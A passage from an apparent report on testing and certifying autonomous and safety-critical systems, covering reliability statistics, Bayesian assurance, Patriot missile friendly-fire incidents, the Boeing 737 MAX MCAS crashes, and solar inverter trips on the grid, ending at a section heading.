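A large fleet can find some faults that no test programme would. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ten thousand machines running continuously would encounter each of those faults about twice a year. This is an advantage of learning from use, but every discovery is also a failure in service, which is acceptable when a telephone exchange drops a call but not when a missile battery malfunctions.

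### The same arithmetic limits tests before deployment

The Pentagon's leadership could use these figures to argue against its critics. If nobody can afford 30,000 realistic engagements on a test range, testing can't prove before deployment that a drone meets the 1-in-10,000 limit. A trial of 30 shots without a failure rules out only failure rates worse than about 10%. Only large-scale use produces enough data, so demanding statistical proof of a very low failure rate before fielding is in effect demanding that the weapon never be fielded, and meanwhile soldiers go without it.

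Researchers working on the problem largely accept the statistical part of this objection. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety", and that some uncertainty would probably remain whatever other methods they used. They recommended pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. Butler and Finelli thought engineers would have to either accept lower reliability targets or stop measuring reliability by experiment, and they liked neither option.

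But the objection applies only to very low failure rates. Three hundred clean trials are enough to rule out a 1% rate of friendly fire, and many weapons could be tested that often. Testing on a range takes as many trials as testing in combat, but the "friendly vehicle" on a range can be an empty hulk. Testers can also concentrate on situations that seem likely to confuse the software, where a single failure reveals a fault. These tests don't give the failure rate in ordinary use, though, unless testers correct for how they chose the situations.

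Machines that rarely have to act are easier to test. A power plant may need its emergency shut-off only once in several years, but engineers can simulate one emergency after another. The highest of the safety integrity levels described earlier allows at most one failure in 10,000 emergencies. Showing that a shut-off meets this limit takes 30,000 simulations without a failure, or about three weeks at one a minute. Butler and Finelli note that flight controls, by contrast, process ten or more inputs every second, which leaves little room to speed up the test.

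Faster computers have made such simulations cheaper since the 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that the main doubt was therefore now about the test equipment, including the program that judges whether each answer is correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was allowed to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, while the system proposed for a newer reactor design was allowed to fail no more than once in a billion.

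Designers can sometimes avoid needing such reliable software. Draft British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also had to have a separate safety mechanism.

### Evidence from design and proof

Besides a machine's record of failures, engineers usually know how it works, who built it and which parts they have checked. The Pentagon already relies on this kind of knowledge for explosives. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Pentagon fields explosive materials after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in 10 million, rates that nobody could establish by trials.

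A bridge designer who is unsure of the load can make the beams thicker, and a bridge that survives a heavy truck will survive a lighter one. Software engineers may have no comparable way to add a safety margin, because a program can handle a thousand difficult scenes correctly and still fail on an easy one that has an unusual combination of inputs.

A developer's good record is also limited evidence that its next system will be safe. When all *n* systems built with a development method have met their safety target and we know nothing else about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 11 in 12 after ten successes. This is encouraging for a buyer who wants a reasonably good drone, but it cannot support a claim that the chance of disaster is one in a million.

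*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. A proof covers every input the specification allows, which no number of trials can do. But the proof may contain an error, and it relies on a description of the machine and its surroundings that may be wrong. It is hard even to write a specification for "do not attack friendly troops" in terms of the pixels in a camera image. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini could not name any class of software for which proof gave practically complete assurance. By 2011 they thought the tools had improved, but complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

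Proving safety is more promising for small, simple parts of a system. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a driverless car's emergency-stop system might avoid machine learning, so that engineers could check it with conventional methods. Runtime assurance applies the same idea.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence from design can reduce the amount of testing needed if assessors have a sound way to combine it with test results. Bayesian statistics offers one. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which describes how likely each possible failure rate is before testing, and revises it as results arrive. When there are few or no failures, the answer depends mostly on the prior. An assessor who chooses a prior for mathematical convenience may therefore build in assumptions that nobody can justify.

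*Conservative Bayesian inference* can limit this danger. Assessors state only the part of the prior they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the drone attacks friendly troops no more than once in 100,000 engagements". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

If the drone has had no failures, it is easy to see what the least favourable curve looks like. Call the rate in the assessors' statement *ε*, their confidence in it *θ*, and the limit they want to prove *p*. The worst case puts all of *θ* at exactly *ε*, so that a good drone is only just as good as they believed. It puts the rest barely above *p*, where a bad drone is hardest to distinguish from a good one. After *n* clean engagements, the confidence that the drone meets the limit is at least:

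*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With *ε* at 1 in 100,000 and *p* at 1 in 10,000, the drone needs the following record:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean engagements needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

Strong evidence from design can cut the required testing by almost three-quarters compared with the basic formula, while weak evidence can raise it above what the formula requires. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of "confidence" differ. The last row is arithmetically correct but somewhat worrying, because an assessor who is confident enough at the start never has to test anything. Someone independent should therefore check the basis for that confidence.

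Zhao and colleagues would derive this confidence from the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults over long use. A simple shut-off valve may have such a history, but new target-recognition software does not, so 90% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 would be hard to defend. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later mailing-list post by one of the researchers who applied the method to cars, concedes that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

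### Staged release

A maker can also release a machine in small numbers and release more only while its record stays good. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption of no prior knowledge, a drone that has completed *a* engagements without failure has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) of completing the next *b* without failure. After 3,000 trial engagements without failure, the chance of completing another 300 the same way is 91%, but for another 30,000 it is 9%.

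A commander who authorises 300 engagements and then stops to review the results therefore takes a much smaller risk than one who equips the whole army at once. Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal version of this approach for driverless cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". Conservative Bayesian predictions limit each stage of deployment, and the limit gradually rises as the cars drive without incident.

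Staging reduces the number of failures that happen before someone can stop the deployment, provided someone is looking for them, but it does not make the drone safer. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that some systems might enter service under less strict requirements, but they wanted this treated openly as a political decision about acceptable risk, not justified with technical evidence that could not support it. For a weapon, that decision would include choosing which people have to live near the first stage of deployment.

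### Software updates

The calculations so far assume that the machine stays the same. If the maker updates the targeting software every week and the fleet makes 1,000 engagements a week, no version gets more than 1,000 engagements. Even a week without failures rules out only failure rates worse than about 1 in 330.

Most updates probably improve a system, so discarding its earlier record completely would be wasteful. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce their reliability as to improve it.

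Newer Bayesian methods let assessors carry over part of the old record if they can support a claim that the new situation is no more dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and is about to drive the same roads in spring and summer. The assessor must state their confidence that the warmer months are at least as safe, and that confidence limits how much the autumn and winter miles count. Zhao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to new versions of a vehicle. For a weapon, version one's combat record cannot show that version two is no worse, so an army that learns from use still needs some assurance before it deploys each update, most likely from testing.

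### An enemy who adapts

A failure rate is an average over the situations a machine meets. Sparrow and colleagues, writing for the Pentagon's developmental testers, doubted that anyone would know the right mix of situations for an autonomous system "even in the absence of an adversary". An enemy makes the problem much worse by looking for situations in which the machine fails.

Suppose that a certain pattern of shadows makes a drone mistake a friendly vehicle for a hostile one, and that the pattern appears by chance in one engagement in 10,000. If the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on captured vehicles left among friendly ones, the drone may make the mistake nearly every time. The 30,000 clean engagements were a fair measure of the risk in ordinary use, but they are of almost no use for estimating the risk once the enemy exploits the pattern.

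Failure rates measured on the test range or in combat will not hold once the enemy changes tactics. Combat does show what the present enemy is doing, which a trial designed two years earlier cannot, and an army that can update its software quickly has a real advantage. Testers can prepare for some of these changes by hiring people to play the enemy and rewarding them for fooling the machine.

### Identical machines that fail together

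The formula also assumes that failures are independent, as they would be if each drone had its own small chance of going wrong. Sparrow and colleagues expect machines that share a design and training to have common-mode failures, which break this assumption.

If 10,000 identical drones each fly once a day for 100 days without a failure, they complete a million clean flights, and the formula would rule out any failure rate above about 3 in a million. But if a particular kind of false navigation signal reaches the whole fleet on one day in 1,000, and every drone fails when it does, the true average is one failure per 1,000 flights, more than 300 times that limit. The fleet would still have a 90% chance of completing its first 100 days without a failure, because it would have had only 100 chances to meet the signal. To rule out such a fault at 95% confidence, the army would need about 3,000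 clean days, or more than eight years, however many drones it flew.

When the signal arrives, 10,000 drones fail together. The long-run average number of failures is the same as if the drones had failed separately, but the army gets no early warning from isolated accidents. Shared failures also undermine the insurance described in the previous section. An insurer that covers 1,000 power plants relies on most of them not having an accident in the same year. If they all run the same faulty controller, the insurer may be no better able to pay than the plants themselves.

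Engineers have tried to avoid common-mode failures by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority result. Butler and Finelli consider a system that runs once a second, with three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, they calculate that two versions will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of a system failure could be as high as 1% in a single hour.

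In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million test inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to programmers making similar mistakes and partly to some inputs being difficult for everyone. Using several versions together is still more reliable than using one, but the improvement is much smaller than a calculation assuming independence would predict.

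It is hard to test whether versions of a program are independent enough. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for a century and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate about one joint failure in 10 billion hours, which is too optimistic by a factor of 1,000. Ten thousand copies of one drone program have even less protection, because they all have the same faults and voting among them cannot correct the resulting errors.

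## Accident investigations: the Patriot missile and the Boeing 737 MAX

A count of failures can show that a machine is dangerous without showing why. Accident investigators reconstruct individual failures from wreckage, recordings and interviews, and sometimes trace them to decisions engineers made decades earlier. They have done this in detail for the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and for the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that crashed in 2018 and 2019. Neither machine was fully autonomous, but in both cases software produced a wrong assessment from sensor data, and people had very little time to overrule it.

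### How a Patriot battery picked its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several launchers. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Secretary, the batteries in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

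The battery's computer classified an approaching object by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answered an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query. The battery sends a radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. If that equipment is broken, the aircraft gives no reply, just like an enemy missile.

Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes Patriot's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The contractor adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the computer has many more chances to confuse one object with another. Hawley's early studies suggested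 that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use that mode.

Patriot crews began using the automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an interception. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no battery shot one down. The Army came home confident in the automatic mode, although one short war without such a shootdown was weak evidence that it was safe.

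### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot battery detected it. The battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the radar. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen instantly.

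The RAF's board of inquiry found a long list of contributory factors, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out. Among them:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad. The board thought they should have matched the missiles that Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
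- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's separate investigation attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF equipment and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. Those rules put a person in charge of the decision, but that person had one minute, little outside information, and training that favoured believing the computer.

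### The F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy and destroyed its radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Commanders had meanwhile told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before anything could fire.

On 2 April, interference between radars made a Patriot computer report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the computers were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found a Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was 30. UPI (2003) reported that he had listed avoiding American Patriots among his top concerns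 in his last e-mail home.

The standby order is a small example of learning from combat. Commanders saw a failure and changed the procedure within days, much faster than any peacetime programme would have. The battery might have fired at the false missile even without the order. But the new procedure worked only if everyone remembered what "ready" meant in automatic mode, and an exercise with a few false tracks might have shown that not everyone did.

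After White's death, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Getting permission usually takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile, so Patriot was effectively out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Commanders who deploy a weapon early can still lose the use of it if its faults appear at a bad moment.

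### What earlier tests had shown

Some of these faults were old news to the Army:

| Fault | Evidence before the war | What the Army did |
|---|---|---|
| IFF equipment failed to identify friends | Poor performance in many training exercises | Never found a robust fix |
| The computer mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles | Operational tests | Left the fault uncorrected and out of crew training |
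| Crews trusted the automatic mode too much | Hawley's warning in 1992 and similar incidents in later operational tests | Cut training and used less experienced crews |
| Nearby radars created false missile tracks | Apparently none | Nothing before the war |

The Defense Science Board called the IFF failures "not exactly a surprise" and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. The finding about anti-radiation missiles comes from Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its autonomous weapons policy. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, quotes him and treats the false tracks as the one fault in the table that testers would have struggled to foresee. A member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (Operation Iraqi Freedom).

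These findings complicate the statistical argument against testing. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. By the formula in the previous section, testers would have needed about 60,000 sorties without a friendly shootdown to rule out a rate that high, more than any test range could provide. They still found the main faults, because a single mistake in a test is enough to reveal one, but the Army had difficulty acting on what it had learned.

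*Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon bought software. The Army and the contractor, Raytheon, fixed the requirements first, then designed, built and tested the system in sequence. Soldiers tried it only near the end, when changing the basic design would have cost too much. The study favors short cycles in which users try early versions and programmers revise them, and it cites the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift as a success. This supports part of what the Pentagon's leadership now wants, but users can do most of this testing in exercises, before anyone fires at a real target.

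Using a weapon in combat doesn't guarantee that its flaws will be fixed either. In 1991 a timing error in the Patriot's software grew as the computer ran, until a battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer so long without restarting it. The legal shields described earlier also left soldiers' families with little means of pressing for a faster repair.

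The Pentagon's defenders can also fairly point to Patriot's record in 2003. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles did any harm. If the Army had kept Patriot at home until its IFF worked perfectly, more people might have died than the three airmen it killed. But several of the remedies would not have delayed the deployment much. The Army could have narrowed the criteria for classifying a target as a missile to fit the threat from Iraq, loaded the missing codes and included false alarms in crew training.

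The Army changed its training afterwards, and commanders accepted that the computer could be wrong. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Friendly fire also still happens with other air-defence systems. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the causes as partly systemic.

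### MCAS and its single sensor

Boeing built the 737 MAX for paying customers under a civilian regulator, so lawsuits and formal approval should have been stronger safeguards than they are for weapons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017 as the latest version of an aircraft that dated from 1967.

The MAX had larger engines, which saved fuel but made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When MCAS calculated that the nose was too high, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

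MCAS relied on an *angle-of-attack sensor*, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it could not detect when they disagreed. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and would do so again after the pilots pulled it up.

Boeing added MCAS to keep the aircraft's behaviour within safe limits. The original version was for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It needed a second kind of sensor to confirm that the aircraft was in one, and it could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016 showed handling problems at low speed as well, engineers extended MCAS to slow flight, removed the need for the second sensor and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. These changes made MCAS itself a hazard, because one faulty sensor could now trigger a much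 stronger movement shortly after take-off, when the pilots had little height in which to recover.

As with Patriot, somebody had seen the danger before the accidents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

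### What the customers wanted and what the regulator knew

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX* (2020) lists competition from Airbus's A320neo among the pressures that led Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Airlines also wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines promised the airline a $1 million discount on each MAX if regulators required such training.

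Boeing therefore had a strong reason to treat MCAS as a minor detail. It decided against a warning light for the system and removed references to it from pilots' manuals. As expert, repeat buyers, airlines are close to the ideal customers for market-driven testing. But at the time of sale they could see the price of training and not the fault in MCAS, so their bargaining over training costs made the aircraft more dangerous.

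The FAA delegated some of the examination to Boeing under a scheme called *Organization Designation Authorization*, which lets a unit of Boeing employees carry out certification work on the agency's behalf. These employees legally represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them. The arrangement differs from full self-certification because the FAA sets the standards, chooses what to delegate and audits the unit. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* defends it on the grounds that the FAA, with roughly 400 certification engineers, could not repeat the work of Boeing's at least 40,000 engineers.

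Delegation fails if important information stays inside the company. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. Key certification engineers, and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed, later told the Department of Transportation's inspector general that they had not known. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. (Prosecutors charged one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.)

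Democratic staff wrote the House report, which accuses the FAA of regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Whether the FAA was captured is a matter of judgement, but Boeing's admission and the inspector general's interviews support the narrower claim that officials approved the aircraft without understanding its most dangerous function.

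### Two crashes in less than five months

On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a MAX belonging to the airline Lion Air. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, realised the problem and told them to switch off the stabiliser's electric power, which allowed them to land safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had switched off the power.

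The next morning's crew therefore took off without the most useful information anyone had about the fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The airline's maintenance was also at fault, and Lion Air already had a poor safety record. Some commentators blamed the pilots, although the captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s. The crew of the previous day's flight survived the malfunction, but the two qualified pilots needed a third to diagnose it.

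After the crash, the FAA issued a directive reminding pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser, but the directive did not mention MCAS. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet would have about one fatal crash every two or three years. At that rate, the chance of another fatal crash within five months was roughly one in seven, and perhaps lower, because airlines had received only a small part of the planned fleet.

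On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and the crash killed 157 people, bringing the total for the two MAX accidents to 346. The first accident had been enough to identify the fault, but the second happened before the repair was finished.

### What the crashes cost Boeing

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and American airlines could not fly it again until November 2020, 20 months later. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. Boeing itself estimated in January 2020 that they would exceed $18 billion. Its settlement with the Justice Department was $2.5 billion, including some compensation that Boeing had already counted.

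Eighteen billion dollars is over $50 million for each person killed, about five times the value that American regulators typically place on preventing a death. According to the economic theory described earlier, a company that expects to pay that much, and can afford it, should take more than enough care, but Boeing did not. Its managers may have thought a crash very unlikely, or the people under pressure to meet the schedule may not have been thinking about losses years later. Either way, the risk of a severe penalty did not lead Boeing to find and fix the fault before it killed anyone, and the largest losses began only after the second crash.

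The MAX case gives little support to advocates of pre-deployment assurance, because the aircraft had passed one of the most demanding approval processes in the world. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the rules. Advocates can reply that the key officials never assessed MCAS in its actual form, and that the failed simulator session should have stopped the design. That is a good argument for making companies disclose test results and having independent people read them, but it also means that a certificate's reliability depends on the information used to grant it.

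### Certification reform

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the people in a manufacturer's delegated unit. Before delegating work on critical design features, the FAA must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Managers who interfere with the unit can face penalties. A 2024 FAA rule required aircraft manufacturers to adopt *safety management systems*, formal procedures for finding and reducing hazards. Boeing meanwhile redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the nose rises too far, and never to push harder than the pilots can pull.

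The news in 2025 and 2026 has been about *airworthiness certificates*, which confirm that one finished aircraft matches its design and is safe to fly, rather than *type certificates*, which cover the design itself. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. Officials tried to give the authority back in 2023. View from the Wing reports that the inspector general found no objective criteria behind the attempt, and that the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, which ended the attempt.

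The FAA was more careful the next time it delegated work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years, and from September Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" whichever of them was inspecting, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing resumed issuing the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

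Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare two inspectors, and other regulators could copy it. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so the trial cannot show how Boeing's inspectors will behave once the comparison ends. The trial also tested only whether Boeing can spot badly built aircraft, so a perfectly built 2018 MAX would have passed despite its dangerous version of MCAS.

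### Hindsight and missing counts

Investigators know the outcome, which can make earlier warnings look clearer than they were. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status, because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided against any discipline and released its findings more than 20 months after White's death (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

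Documents written before an accident, such as Hawley's 1992 paper, are better evidence of what people could have known. *Machine Failing* uses another, an audit of the Navy's Aegis air-defence system. The auditors finished their interviews in March 1988, a few months before the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and they had already identified problems with the system.

Even a genuine warning is hard to interpret without knowing how many other warnings there were. Test reports on a complex weapon may list hundreds of faults, most of which never hurt anyone. Investigators start from the accident and find the warning that came true, but they don't examine the false alarms. An army that waited to fix every fault might never field the weapon, so advocates of testing need a way to identify the serious ones in advance.

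Successful approvals leave even less evidence. The House committee concluded that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules showed the regulatory system to be "fundamentally flawed". The crashes do show that compliance was not enough, but the investigation could not establish how many other accidents the same system had prevented, because nobody investigates a crash that was avoided when a certification engineer rejected part of a design. Patriot's record in 2003 is only slightly easier to judge. The Defense Science Board could count the nine missiles that the batteries engaged, but it could not count the people those missiles would have killed.

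## Disturbance records: automatic controls in the power grid

An accident investigation usually covers one or two machines, but power grid records can show how thousands reacted to the same event, because instruments across the network log voltage, frequency and output all day. Since 2016, these records have repeatedly shown many solar plants cutting their output at the same moment, although the plants were undamaged.

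The cause was the software in their *inverters*, the devices that turn direct current from solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines into the alternating current the grid carries. An inverter is an autonomous system, but it follows fixed rules and does not learn.

### How an inverter decides whether to stay connected

The voltage on North American power lines rises and falls 60 times a second, a frequency of 60 hertz. In a conventional power station, a heavy turbine turns in step with the voltage, and its momentum carries it through a brief disturbance. A solar plant has no turbine and supplies the grid through inverters. Most inverters measure the grid's voltage and match their output to it, using a routine called a *phase-locked loop* that tracks where the voltage is in its cycle.

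When a short circuit (a *fault*) occurs on a power line, automatic switches usually isolate the line within about a twentieth of a second. Until then, voltage dips over a wide area and the waveform becomes distorted. An inverter can keep supplying current (*ride-through*), stop supplying current but stay connected until the voltage recovers (*momentary cessation*), or shut down, typically for five minutes (*trip*).

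Power plants have good reasons to disconnect from the grid. Abnormal voltage can damage their electronics, and a small solar installation that kept a fallen line live could electrocute a repair crew. But supply and demand on a grid must balance from moment to moment. If many plants disconnect together, the frequency drops, and if it drops far enough, automatic relays cut power to some customers to save the rest of the system.

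### The Blue Cut fire, 2016

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit body that writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it in the United States. On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in California's Cajon Pass caused 15 faults on nearby transmission lines, and solar plants cut their output after four of them. NERC investigated. According to its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the largest loss was 1,178 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor, after a fault that lasted 42 milliseconds.

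About 700 MW of this came from a measurement error. The fault made the waveform jump, and the software in one model of inverter, which calculated frequency almost instantaneously, interpreted the jump as a frequency below 57 hertz. Its settings told it to trip within 10 milliseconds at that level. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. Another 450 MW or so came from inverters that paused because of low voltage and then took about two minutes to return to full output. Roughly 100 MW tripped because of excess direct current, which the manufacturers could not yet explain. (These figures are rounded, so they add up to slightly more than the total.)

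Manufacturers reproduced the frequency error by playing recordings of the fault into their inverters. The remedy was to make the inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency. Learning from use worked quickly here, but the manufacturers could have run much the same test before selling the inverters, because it needed only a recording of a line fault.

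The official standards had made the problem worse. NERC's standard listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 hertz and below. NERC meant that plants were allowed to disconnect at those frequencies, but many manufacturers thought they had to. The electrical code also required solar developers to buy inverters certified by the testing organisation UL, whose tests drew on a standard for small generators on local lines. That standard favoured quick disconnection, so large plants needed inverters certified for behaviour that conflicted with NERC's rules. This is awkward for advocates of pre-deployment assurance, because independent testers had helped to spread the fault by checking the product against the wrong requirement.

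Once the local utility and California's grid operator knew what to look for, they found 11 such events between August 2016 and May 2017, including the four on the day of the fire.

### Odessa, 2021 and 2022

NERC sent alerts to the industry in 2017 and 2018 and published detailed guidelines in 2018 and 2019. California had more disturbances anyway, and on 9 May 2021 Texas had its first large one. A surge arrester, which protects equipment from voltage spikes, failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa. The station lost 192 MW. Solar plants up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 MW, about a quarter of the state's solar output at the time. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) breaks down the solar losses:

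| What happened | Output lost |
|---|---|
| Inverters lost track of the voltage cycle and shut down | 389 MW |
| Inverters detected a voltage spike | 269 MW |
| Inverters paused, and the plant's main controller slowed their return | 153 MW |
| Relays on one plant's internal lines detected high voltage | 147 MW |
| Inverters misread the frequency | 48 MW |
| A relay with no time delay detected low frequency | 21 MW |
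| Unknown or not analysed | 85 MW |

Misread frequency, the main problem in 2016, accounted for only 48 MW this time, and other faults accounted for the rest. The earlier repair may have helped, although these were different plants in a different state.

Recordings from one plant showed how a voltage spike arose. During the fault, the plant's inverters injected extra current to support the low voltage. They kept injecting it for a moment after the voltage recovered, which pushed their own voltage above 130% of normal, and they shut down to prevent damage. The manufacturer had built the 130% limit permanently into the inverters, so the plant's staff could not change it.

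The inverters at the plant in the third row could have recovered quickly, but the main controller limited how fast output could rise. That limit helps operators balance the grid in normal conditions, but nobody had coordinated it with the inverters' response to a fault.

A smaller disturbance followed on 26 June. One plant had tripped in May because its inverters lost synchronization with the grid voltage. The inverters were being updated between the two events, but in June the plant tripped again, this time because of excess current. The investigators wondered whether disabling one protective function would leave another to shut down the plant.

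On 4 June 2022 another fault near Odessa caused solar plants to drop 1,711 MW of output. Conventional generators lost a further 844 MW, bringing the total close to the largest sudden loss that the Texas grid is designed to withstand. NERC's investigation found many of the same causes as in 2021, some of them at the same plants. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* (2023) describes another widespread loss of solar output, in Utah. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, by WECC, the body that oversees grid reliability in the western states, lists four more in 2024, including one of 1,046 MW.

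### Why studies, tests and audits missed the faults

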